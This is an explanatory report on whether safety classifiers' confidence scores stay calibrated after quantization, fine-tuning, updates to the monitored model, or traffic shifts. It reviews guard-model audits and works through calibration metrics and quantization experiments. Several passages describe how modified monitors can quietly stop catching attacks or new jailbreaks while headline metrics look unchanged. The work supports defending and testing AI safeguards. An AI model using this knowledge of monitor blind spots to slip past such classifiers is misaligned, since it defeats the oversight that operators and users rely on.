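# Whether confidence scores from safety classifiers stay meaningful after model modification

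## What does a safety classifier's confidence score mean?

A safety classifier is a model that labels the inputs, outputs, or both of another AI system, called the monitored model, as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants place these classifiers between users and the monitored model because training that model to refuse harmful requests does not stop every jailbreak (a prompt written to get around its safeguards). After the classifier checks the text, the company's system lets it through, blocks it, or sends it to a stronger check.

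Commercial AI systems now commonly use such classifiers. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page of developer documentation for its Claude models, describes what happens when a classifier is triggered. The developer receives a response marked as a refusal, with a policy category such as cyber or biological harm, and can have the request retried on another Claude model. Anthropic warns that benign security work and useful life-science research can also trigger the classifiers.

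The category that a safety classifier shows the developer is usually based on a confidence score, which is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the classifier assigns to its label. The operator picks a threshold, a score at which the system blocks, passes or escalates an item, and tests it on a set of examples. Later, the operator may compress the classifier to save money or retrain it on new data, the monitored model may be updated, or a different kind of user may start using it. Whether a threshold of 0.8 still means the same thing after such changes is an open question. Few researchers have tested modified safety classifiers directly, so much of the evidence comes from general language models and from simulation.

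### Guard models and probes

A guard model is a safety classifier built from a language model. Developers train an existing model further on conversations with safety labels, until it answers a fixed instruction ("is this message safe under the following policy?") with one of a fixed set of words. Well-known examples are the Llama Guard family, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prompt classification, where the guard model sees only the user's message, from response classification, where it also sees the monitored model's answer. Most guard models first give a verdict of safe or unsafe, which is the part that matters here, and name a category of harm only if the verdict is unsafe.

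A guard model reads text, so it can work with any monitored model. However, it requires running a second language model on every exchange, which can double the cost of the service if the two models are similar in size.

A probe is a much smaller classifier that takes a language model's activations as its input. Activations are long lists of numbers that the model produces at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained their probes on activations from a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, using prompts labeled by whether they sought help with a cyberattack. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic.

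Operators also combine the two. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a probe screens all traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges to a second stage, where a probe and a fine-tuned language model jointly classify them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Many more false alarms are acceptable in a first stage that only escalates than in a stage that blocks, so the two stages need different thresholds, and a change in either stage's scores disrupts the whole system.

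### How the score is made

A guard model does not produce a probability of harm as such. Like any language model it produces a logit, a raw number that can be positive or negative, for every token in its vocabulary. The usual method takes the logits of the two label tokens, ignores all the others, and turns the pair into probabilities that add up to 1. With $\ell_U$ for the logit of "unsafe" and $\ell_S$ for the logit of "safe", *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) gives the formula as:

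$$p_U = \frac{e^{\ell_U}}{e^{\ell_U} + e^{\ell_S}}, \qquad p_S = 1 - p_U$$

Suppose a user's message yields a logit of 2.0 for "unsafe" and 0.5 for "safe". Then $e^{2.0}$ is about 7.39 and $e^{0.5}$ about 1.65, and 7.39 divided by their sum, 9.04, is 0.82. The guard model labels the message "unsafe" with a confidence of 0.82. A system would block the message at a threshold of 0.5 but allow it at 0.9. If the unsafe probability were 0.10 instead, the label would be "safe" with a confidence of 0.90. Systems normally apply the threshold to the unsafe probability, while much of the research on calibration studies confidence in the predicted label, and the two are easy to confuse.

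The score depends only on the difference between the two logits, because the formula reduces to the sigmoid function $p_U = 1/(1 + e^{-(\ell_U - \ell_S)})$. Logits of 12.0 and 10.5 would therefore also give 0.82. A modification that raises both logits equally does not change the score, but one that narrows the difference from 1.5 to 1.3 lowers it from 0.82 to 0.79. A system that blocks inputs scoring above 0.8 would then allow an input it used to block.

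Renormalising over two tokens also discards how much of the full-vocabulary probability they held together. If "unsafe" and "safe" together hold 99% of it, the score is a fair summary of the model's output. If they hold 10%, the model was probably going to write something else, but the two-token formula can still return a high score such as 0.82. In the experiments in *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), the label tokens typically held nearly all of the probability because the prompt ended partway through a line of code where only a label could follow. This may no longer hold if an operator changes the prompt or retrains the model.

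Spelling causes a smaller version of the same problem. *Granite Guardian* (2024), a guard model that answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a text is risky, adds up the probabilities of each word's variants among the most likely tokens. Suppose the model gives "Yes" 0.40, "yes" 0.25, "No" 0.30 and "no" 0.05. Counting only the capitalised tokens gives a score of 0.57 (0.40 / 0.70), while counting all four gives 0.65. A threshold chosen under one scoring rule therefore can't be assumed to work under the other.

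A probe reaches its score by a shorter road. In the simplest version, which Cunningham and colleagues write out, the probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies the sigmoid:

$$p = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi + b)$$

Here $\psi$ is the list of activations, $W$ the weights and $b$ the constant. If the sum is 1.5, the score is 0.82, as for the guard model above. Both types of classifier convert a single number into a score between 0 and 1, but the guard model computes that number from text with its own weights, while the probe computes it from another model's activations.

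The score lies between 0 and 1 because the sigmoid only outputs values in that range, but neither formula makes it a probability in the everyday sense. To find out whether 82 of 100 messages with a score of 0.82 are unsafe, an operator has to count the unsafe ones.

### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, at every confidence level $p$, a share $p$ of its decisions at that level is correct. No finite test can check every level separately, so researchers sort decisions into bins of similar confidence. The standard summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) took over from earlier work and which most later studies use:

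$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

$N$ is the number of decisions, $M$ is the number of bins, and $|B_m|$ is the number of decisions in bin $m$; acc is the share of a bin's decisions that are right, and conf is their average confidence. If a classifier makes 100 decisions at a confidence of 0.9 and 70 are right, the gap is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. With no other decisions, the ECE is also 0.2, or 20%. If the classifier makes another 100 decisions at a confidence of 0.6 and 55 are right, the gap in that bin is 0.05. Each bin holds half the decisions, so the ECE is now 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125. The same 2017 paper also describes maximum calibration error, the gap in the worst bin, which is still 0.2 in this example.

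The classifier in this example is overconfident in both bins. Real guard models are also overconfident. Liu and colleagues tested nine unmodified models and measured an average ECE above 10% in each.

An average over all decisions can hide errors in the decisions that matter most. Suppose a classifier labels 990 of 1,000 messages "safe" with a confidence of 0.99, and 980 of those labels are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is close to zero. It labels the other ten "unsafe" with a confidence of 0.85, but only four of those labels are right, a gap of 0.45. The ECE is only about 0.005, even though six of the ten blocks are mistakes. Classifiers label most live traffic "safe" too, so a low ECE on that traffic is weak evidence about the blocks.

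### Three things a score can offer

People who call a confidence score meaningful may have one or more of three properties in mind. The first is calibration, which means that the score is a true probability, so about nine in ten items scored 0.9 are unsafe. The second is discrimination, which means that unsafe items score higher than safe ones, whatever the absolute values. The third is a dependable threshold, which means that the cutoff keeps producing the false alarm rate the operator chose it for.

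The usual measure of discrimination is ROC-AUC: the chance that a randomly picked unsafe item has a higher score than a randomly picked safe one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is a coin toss. (Work on question answering often uses the same measure for a different comparison, correct answers against incorrect ones.)

The invented cases below each involve 100 items and a system that blocks any item with a score above 0.5.

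| Case | Scores, with the share of those items that is unsafe | True probability? | ROC-AUC | Safe items blocked | Unsafe items caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 for 50 items (10%), 0.9 for 50 items (90%) | Yes | 0.90 | 10% | 90% |
| Inflated scores | 0.6 for 50 items (10%), 0.95 for 50 items (90%) | No | 0.90 | 100% | 100% |
| One score for all | 0.5 for 100 items (50%) | Yes | 0.50 | 0% | 0% |
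| Missed attacks | 0.1 for 85 items (47%), 0.9 for 15 items (67%) | No | 0.55 | 10% | 20% |
| Harder traffic | 0.1 for 20 items (10%), 0.9 for 80 items (90%) | Yes | 0.83 | 31% | 97% |

Inflating a classifier's scores without changing their order makes the scores misleading but leaves ROC-AUC the same. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so no rescaling that preserves the order can change it. This applies to harmful rescalings and to helpful ones such as temperature scaling, a common repair that divides the logits by a constant. An operator who checks only ROC-AUC could see 0.90 both before and after a modification, even if the modified system blocks every safe message it receives.

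*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes calibration, which is whether scores match the average error rate, from discrimination, which is whether they identify the items that are errors. If half the items in a set are unsafe, a classifier that gives every item 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to tell safe items from unsafe ones.

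The case of the missed attacks is probably the most dangerous, because the false alarm rate, which operators watch most closely, stays at 10%. Users complain no more than before, but the share of unsafe items caught has dropped from 90% to 20%. In the last case, the classifier is still calibrated and ranks fairly well, but a filter now sends it mostly suspicious material. A larger share of the safe items it receives looks unsafe, so the false alarm rate triples.

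Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ranking should take priority. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats ranking as less interpretable and less useful for deployment. Chegini and colleagues cite earlier work that favours ranking measures over ECE, and add that any average, including ECE and ROC-AUC, can hide what happens at the threshold an operator uses. Chegini and colleagues have the better case for a system that blocks automatically at a fixed threshold, since no one reads the score. Calibration matters more when a person sees the score, or when the operator combines scores from several classifiers or weighs the harm of a mistake against its likelihood. It also matters for abstention, where the system declines to decide on uncertain items and passes them on.

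### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

Chegini and colleagues recommend measuring recall at a fixed false positive rate, which is the share of unsafe items caught when the threshold lets the classifier flag only a set share of safe items. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 safe items and allows a false positive rate of 1%, or ten false alarms. The evaluator sets the threshold at the score that only ten safe items exceed, say 0.93. If 124 out of 200 unsafe items score above 0.93, recall at a 1% false positive rate is 62%. The same classifier might catch 90% of unsafe items at a threshold of 0.5, but with more false alarms than any operator would accept.

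False-positive rates must be low because nearly all traffic is harmless. Chegini and colleagues argue that a classifier that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary requests would spoil the service for millions of people, and that deployed systems often need rates below 1%. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack.

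Choosing the score at which a classifier blocks a request is as much a policy choice as a technical one. In a post on the cyber safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifier blocks anyway so that it misses fewer harmful ones. The company made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models and accepted more false alarms.

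A strict limit on false alarms makes the threshold depend on very few scores. If the limit is 0.1%, a test set of 1,000 safe items allows only one false alarm, so the one or two highest scores determine the threshold. Even with 100,000 items, it depends on the top hundred. ECE and ROC-AUC average over the whole test set, so changes to those hundred scores barely affect them. A modification could therefore leave both metrics almost unchanged and still multiply the false alarms.

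The source of the score also matters. Some systems ask the model to state its confidence in words or figures instead of using the logits. Chegini and colleagues found that stated confidence did much worse than logit-based scores at low false positive rates. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught no unsafe items on several datasets.

### What can change after the operator sets the threshold

A threshold is a number in a configuration file, and it stays the same when the classifier, the monitored model or the traffic changes.

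Operators change the classifier for cost or policy reasons. Quantization is the main way to cut cost. A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights, which developers commonly store in 16 bits each. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, often eight or four. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the weights have to be rounded. If the permitted values in some part of the model run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.1. At four bits, a guard model with eight billion weights shrinks from about 16 gigabytes to about four and usually runs faster. Each rounding error is tiny, but the errors pass through every layer and can widen or narrow the gap between the two label logits, which determines the score.

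Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. An operator might do it to add a category of harm, to adapt a general guard model to medical or legal conversations, or to reduce false alarms. Unlike quantization, which is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, fine-tuning is meant to change it. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the desired label for each example more probable, which also affects how the model classifies texts unlike any of the examples. Changes to live classifiers are routine. For example, Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier after launch so that it would flag far fewer harmless requests.

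Updating the monitored model affects guard models and probes differently. A guard model receives the new model's answers as text, which may be longer, more hedged or in a different style from the answers in its training data. Liu and colleagues found that the ECE of the same guard model varied widely with the model whose answers it judged. If the guard model checks only user prompts, the update does not change its score for a given prompt. A probe, however, takes the monitored model's activations as input, so retraining or quantizing that model changes the probe's input even when the user's text is identical.

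The traffic a classifier receives changes without anyone deciding to change it, as users bring new topics, languages and jailbreaks, and longer documents. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a classifier was tested on and the data it receives in use. Kramár and colleagues identify it as the key weakness of probes, and found the shift from short prompts to very long ones especially hard to handle.

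Confidence scores can become miscalibrated even when the kinds of messages stay the same, because the base rate, the share of unsafe items in the traffic, can change. Test sets usually have a much higher base rate than live traffic. Suppose half of a test set is unsafe and the classifier is well calibrated on it, so nine in ten items that score 0.9 are unsafe. If only one in 1,000 live messages is unsafe, and the safe and unsafe messages are otherwise like those in the test set, the odds that an item scoring 0.9 is unsafe fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 999, or less than 1%. ROC-AUC and the false alarm rate stay the same, because neither depends on the ratio of unsafe to safe items.

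## How reliable are the scores before anyone modifies the classifier?

A guard model that gives bad scores after quantization may have given bad scores before it. Three audits show how large the errors are in unmodified guard models, but none of them covers probes.

Liu and colleagues did the most detailed audit, testing nine openly available guard models on twelve public benchmarks in which every item is labeled safe or unsafe. Six of the models could classify prompts, and all nine could classify responses. Liu and colleagues count an ECE above 10% as poor calibration. On prompts, the models' average ECE ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard (Meta). On responses, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge (Shanghai AI Lab) to 28.0%.

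The averages combine very different results from individual datasets. Llama Guard's ECE was 9.0% on OpenAI Moderation, a set of mostly safe prompts, and 68.1% on HarmBench Prompt, a set of 239 prompts that are all unsafe. Llama Guard misclassified half of the HarmBench prompts as safe. WildGuard showed the opposite pattern, with an ECE of 33.8% on OpenAI Moderation and 6.3% on HarmBench Prompt. Which guard appears better calibrated therefore depends on which of these sets an operator uses for testing.

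Scores also cluster near the top of the scale. On the test prompts of WildGuardMix, a dataset built alongside WildGuard, most decisions by Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence between 0.9 and 1. These included wrong decisions as well as right ones, so high confidence doesn't reliably show which decisions can go unchecked. However, Liu and colleagues found that MD-Judge and the two Aegis guards from NVIDIA were not overconfident, although their average ECE was still above 10%. ECE counts gaps between confidence and accuracy in either direction, so an underconfident guard also gets a high value.

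Llama Guard models tend to err by labelling unsafe content as safe. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.9% of the unsafe WildGuardMix prompts but flagged only 4.4% of the safe ones. Lowering the threshold slightly would not catch a missed prompt to which the model assigned a 0.02 probability of being unsafe.

### What a blank message scores

Liu and colleagues also tested the guards with two harmless user messages, one containing only a space and the other only the word "unsafe".

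| Guard model | Probability of "safe" for a space | Probability of "safe" for the word "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 92.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 53.1% |
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 18.2% |
| Aegis (Permissive) | 53.1% | 16.5% |
| Aegis (Defensive) | 29.4% | 9.5% |

WildGuard correctly labels a blank message "safe", with 99.5% confidence. But the guards' scores differ widely on this message even though it contains no evidence. The defensive version of Aegis labels it "unsafe" with a confidence of 0.71. The same built-in bias presumably accounts for part of the score on a real message. Some guards also change their scores sharply in response to very little text. In the second column, one word with no request attached moves the original Llama Guard from a fairly confident "safe" to "unsafe" with a confidence of 0.82.

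In a related test, Liu and colleagues asked the three Llama Guard models to classify a blank response to 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts. A blank response is harmless whatever the prompt, but Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones, so its score depended largely on the prompt. A response score like this can be wrong even when the model has classified the prompt correctly.

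### Newer guard models

The audit by Liu and colleagues predates several guards now in use. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) is a later comparison that includes Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. It averages results over seven datasets and reports the Brier score and log loss as well as ECE. Lower is better for all three. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the unsafe probability and the true label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe). Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the guard gave to the true label, so confident mistakes increase it the most.

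| Guard model (billions of weights) | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard (8) | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8) | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard (7) | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian (5) | 11.8% | 0.108 | 0.35 |
| ShieldGemma (9) | 11.9% | 0.119 | 0.40 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12) | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard (8) | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| ShieldGemma (27) | 16.1% | 0.166 | 0.51 |
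| Granite Guardian (2) | 25.8% | 0.207 | 0.63 |

LLaDA-Guard, in the top row, is the authors' own model. They chose the datasets and the settings for the other guards, so its narrow lead over Llama Guard 3 deserves some caution. The other guards' figures are more useful here because the authors had less at stake in how those compare with one another.

Newer and larger guards are not clearly better calibrated. Llama Guard 4 does worse than Llama Guard 3 on all three measures, and the largest ShieldGemma does worse than the middle-sized one. Llama Guard 4's log loss is higher than the 0.69 a classifier would get by giving every item a score of 0.5, even though its ECE is unremarkable. A few extreme mistakes probably explain this. An unsafe message given an unsafe probability of 0.3 adds 1.2 to the total log loss before averaging, while one given a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9. In ECE, a single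 decision can add at most 1 before averaging.

Qwen3Guard was the best of the tested guards at ranking unsafe items above safe ones, but Lek and colleagues found that it made substantially more mistakes than LLaDA-Guard at confidence above 0.9.

### Why the audits disagree

Llama Guard 3 has an average ECE of 9.5% in the later comparison by Lek and colleagues, but Liu and colleagues measured 16.1% on prompts and 24.0% on responses. The choice of datasets is one reason for the difference. Lek and colleagues included a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of them, and its ECE on the set was 23.8%, compared with 7.5% for Llama Guard 3. Without that set, WildGuard's average would be 8.8% and Llama Guard 3's 9.8%, which reverses their order.

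Both audits used SafeRLHF, a set of prompts with responses, but they tested different selections from it. Liu and colleagues drew 2,000 items at random. Lek and colleagues kept only prompts that came with both a safe and an unsafe response, then sampled 1,000 prompt-response pairs from those. WildGuard's ECE was 23.3% on the first selection and 6.0% on the second.

Even when both audits used the released OpenAI Moderation test set, Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 13.9% in one and 7.1% in the other. Audits can also differ in the instruction given to the guard, the number of bins and the treatment of very long prompts, and any of these can change the result.

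A third audit, *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), does not promote a new guard model. It tested four guards on six benchmarks, each with about 200 items split evenly between safe and unsafe. ECE averaged 7.6% for Aegis, 9.2% for WildGuard, 15.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 17.8% for the middle-sized ShieldGemma. Aegis had the lowest average here, but in the audit by Liu and colleagues both versions of Aegis did worse on prompts than WildGuard and Llama Guard 3. Aegis and WildGuard had an advantage in Hu's test because their training data overlapped with some of the benchmarks. General language models given the same task did worse than any of the four guards, with an average ECE of 20.5%.

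ECE depends on the dataset as well as the model, and to some extent on the test procedure, so a published figure can't serve as the baseline for a before-and-after comparison. If an operator reads that a guard has an ECE of 9.5%, quantizes it and measures 14% on the company's own traffic, the difference may have nothing to do with quantization. To isolate the effect of quantization, the operator has to run both versions on the same items with the same instruction and bins.

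Small samples also inflate ECE, as Hu notes. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier makes ten decisions at a confidence of 0.9. It will often get eight or ten right instead of nine, and either result gives an ECE of 0.1. Averaged over many such samples, ECE is about 0.07, although the true calibration error is zero. Some benchmarks in these audits are small enough for this to matter. One prompt set that Liu and colleagues used has 100 items, divided among 15 bins.

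### Why the scores run high

Part of the cause lies in how developers train these models. Each training example usually carries a hard label, which means that it counts as entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Training then lowers the log loss on that label. If $d$ is the gap between the logit of the recorded label and the logit of the other label, the loss on one example is

$$L = \ln(1 + e^{-d})$$

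The loss keeps falling as the gap $d$ grows, so the model can always slightly reduce its loss on examples it already gets right by becoming more certain. A gap of 2.2 gives a probability of 0.90 and a loss of 0.105, while a gap of 4.6 gives 0.99 and 0.010. A borderline message that six of ten people would call unsafe goes into training as "unsafe", and the loss rewards a score near 1 rather than 0.6.

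One remedy, label smoothing, moves some of the target probability to the other label. With a target of 0.95, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two logits is 2.94, and a larger gap raises it. *FedLAS* (2026), a study of neural networks in general, describes smoothing as a way to improve calibration. However, *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that standard smoothing adjusts every example by the same amount, whether or not people agree on its label.

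Lek and colleagues blame a second feature, the single deciding token. Training rewards a conventional guard model only for its verdict, so it just has to find something that separates safe from unsafe training examples, which may be no more than a telling phrase. To test this, they revealed prompts to several guards from left to right, a tenth at a time. Scores often jumped from low to nearly certain when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, even if the rest of the prompt made it harmless. LLaDA-Guard instead estimates how probable the whole text is under each label and compares the two probabilities. Its scores rose more gradually.

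This is good evidence that the guards react to fragments, but weaker evidence that giving the verdict in a single token causes their poor calibration, because LLaDA-Guard also differs from the other guards in its base model and training data. The reported comparison with a single-token verdict from the same trained model covers ranking and accuracy, but not calibration. MD-Judge and Aegis also give their verdict in a single token, and Liu and colleagues did not find them overconfident.

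Other evidence suggests that wording influences the scores too much. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) gives examples in which rephrasing a sentence changed Llama Guard 3's score. "That's a great point" scored 0.98, but "Boom! That's the truth" scored 0.61. These examples were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common such swings are.

### When people disagree about the label

Measuring calibration requires knowing which decisions are right, but people often disagree about safety labels. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) asked people to relabel 1,275 difficult prompts from WildGuardMix, all of which another classifier had given a harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65. Where several people labelled the same prompt, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.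 The new labels matched the original ones on only 72% of the prompts.

A guard that reproduced the new labels exactly would therefore match the original labels 72% of the time. If its average confidence were 0.95, it would look overconfident by 23 percentage points when measured against the original labels, even though the people who relabelled the prompts would accept all its decisions. The disagreement is surely smaller on ordinary prompts, but a threshold matters most on borderline ones.

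Disagreement extends beyond hand-picked cases. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five language models label responses about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a common safety dataset. Every pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the items. They expect people to disagree more, because earlier studies found that models disagree with each other less than human labellers do.

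Labellers can disagree for three reasons: they misunderstand the task, the policy is unclear, or they hold different values. In a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people, some raters marked a conversation as unsafe because of what the user had written, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Better instructions could fix that mistake. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing outright. The policy didn't specify whether changing the subject was good enough, so those conversations had no correct label to calibrate a classifier against.

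A majority vote hides this problem without solving it. Suppose seven in ten people would call each of 100 messages unsafe, and a classifier gives every message a score of 0.7. The majority label is "unsafe" for all 100, so the classifier is 100% accurate at 70% confidence, which gives it an ECE of 30%. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) uses cases like this to argue against measuring calibration by majority vote, because a classifier could lower its ECE only by misrepresenting how divided people are. If the test compared each score with the label of one randomly chosen person per message, the same classifier would be perfectly calibrated.

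*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), a study of language models as labellers, states what each expected calibration error is measured against, such as agreement with one person or with the majority. The same practice would suit safety classifiers. At best, a score of 0.82 means that the people who labelled the test set would have called the message unsafe 82% of the time. An operator with a stricter or looser policy can't assume that figure applies to its own decisions.

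## What does quantization do to the scores?

The size of the rounding errors in a quantized classifier depends on how far apart the permitted values are. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, simulated a common form of quantization on small language models. Their program divides the weights into groups, often of 128, and spaces the permitted values evenly between the smallest and largest weight in each group. With $b$ bits per weight, the spacing is

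$$s = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^b - 1}$$

For weights between −0.8 and 0.7, the available values are 0.1 apart at four bits and about 0.006 apart at eight. Rounding can move a weight by up to 0.05 at four bits but no more than 0.003 at eight. One unusually large weight widens the spacing for its whole group, so smaller groups usually have smaller errors, though they take slightly more memory.

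### From a rounded weight to a different score

Each layer of a model multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products, so the rounding errors add up too. Some errors raise the sum and others lower it, so they mostly cancel, but not completely. The next layer, whose weights are also rounded, therefore receives slightly wrong inputs. By the last layer, the difference between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits has usually changed a little, which changes the score.

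Suppose rounding lowers that difference by 0.5 for two messages. For the first, it falls from 0.2 to −0.3, so the unsafe probability drops from 0.55 to 0.43 and the label flips from "unsafe" to "safe". For the second, it falls from 4.0 to 3.5, and the probability drops only from 0.982 to 0.971. The label is still "unsafe", but a system that blocks at 0.975 now lets the message through.

The same shift changes the two scores by different amounts because the sigmoid is steepest in the middle. A small shift in the logit difference changes the score by about a quarter of the shift when the difference is near 0, and by less than a fiftieth when it is near 4.0. But a high threshold also leaves less room for the score to fall before crossing it. The threshold of 0.975 corresponds to a logit difference of 3.66, so the second message was only 0.34 above it before the shift.

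Most of the research counts changed labels. In a classifier with two labels, the label changes only when the difference between the two labels' scores crosses zero. These studies find that confident decisions are stable, which is true of the labels. But for an operator who blocks messages at 0.975, a confident score can cross that threshold without changing the label, and a count of changed labels misses this.

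### Equal accuracy can hide changed decisions

Developers usually judge a quantized model by its accuracy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compares chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with quantized copies. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The paper calls these changes flips. Only one scheme, with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, caused a negligible number of them.

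The gains and losses cancel, even though a model has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, because its wrong answers are less stable. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the largest Llama 2 model's preferred option led the runner-up by an average of 0.76 in probability when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

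In a safety classifier with two labels, every wrong decision that changes becomes right, so new mistakes and corrections can cancel out even more easily. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 messages right. If quantization changes 1% of the right decisions and 9% of the wrong ones, nine decisions become wrong and nine become right. Accuracy is still 90%, but the nine new mistakes may include attacks that the operator had tested and believed the system would block.

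Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, extended this work to 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models. The share of next-token choices that changed closely followed total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all tokens. The median ratio between the two was 1.05. For a guard model with two labels, total variation is the absolute change in the unsafe probability. If the same ratio held for guard models, an average score change of 0.03 would mean about 3% of the labels had flipped. No one seems to have checked this.

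Felicio also found that compression pushes close decisions toward the boundary about as often as away from it. At a strict threshold, this would still increase false alarms, because far more safe messages lie just below the threshold than just above it. Suppose 100 safe messages exceed the threshold, 165 would exceed it if it were 0.5 lower in logit terms, and 61 would if it were 0.5 higher. If rounding raises the logit difference by 0.5 for a random half of the messages and lowers it by 0.5 for the rest, the expected number of false alarms is half of 165 plus half of 61, or 113. That is a 13% increase from random errors alone, with no overall drift in the scores.

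### A classifier at several precisions

In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) quantized Laya, a model with 421 million weights that reads a text and a question and returns a probability for each of several named answers. This is the experiment closest to testing a safety classifier. Laya's tasks, such as routing support tickets and judging sentiment, don't involve safety, but an operator could set thresholds on its scores as they would on a safety classifier's.

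All columns in the table but the last cover 1,494 synthetic items, most of them similar to Laya's training data. The last column covers 800 public benchmark questions unlike anything in that data.

| Weights | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Decisions changed | Decisions changed on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision (32 bits) | 87.3% | 92.3% | 5.8% | – | – |
| 8 bits, one spacing per output channel | 87.5% | 92.2% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 3.4% |
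| 6 bits, groups of 32 | 87.6% | 92.4% | 5.9% | 1.5% | 5.9% |
| 4 bits, groups of 32 | 85.8% | 90.4% | 5.4% | 5.5% | 21.4% |
| 4 bits, one spacing per output channel | 85.2% | 87.5% | 6.3% | 9.6% | 36.5% |

At four bits with small groups, ECE is slightly lower than at full precision, although one decision in 18 has changed. So a stable ECE is not evidence that a quantized classifier makes the same decisions. In the last row, average confidence is almost five percentage points lower, but ECE has barely changed. Fewer decisions would probably reach a fixed high threshold, so the system would block less.

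Even at full precision, Laya answered only 37% of the unfamiliar questions correctly, and its top two options usually had similar scores. Quantizing its weights to 4 bits in small groups changed 171 of its 800 answers. 52 went from right to wrong, 48 went from wrong to right, and the rest were wrong both times. Quantization could similarly change a safety classifier's decisions on a new kind of jailbreak, and an operator who tested the quantized version only on old attacks would not see those changes.

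Compression changed Laya's decisions most often where its confidence was lowest. Averaged over six kinds of compression, 23.4% of decisions changed in the least confident fifth of items, compared with 2.6% in the most confident fifth. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) found a similar pattern in a small image classifier, where 6-bit weights changed 3.4% of all decisions but 16.9% of those near the decision boundary.

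The number of bits alone is a poor guide to how much quantization changes a model's decisions, because the method also matters. Khan and Tiwari also tried a standard 8-bit option in the PyTorch software library that rounds the activations as well as the weights. It changed 30% of Laya's decisions and cut accuracy to about 67%. When they left one type of layer at full precision, the share of changed decisions fell to 2.9%. At four bits, using a single spacing for each whole weight matrix changed 76% of decisions.

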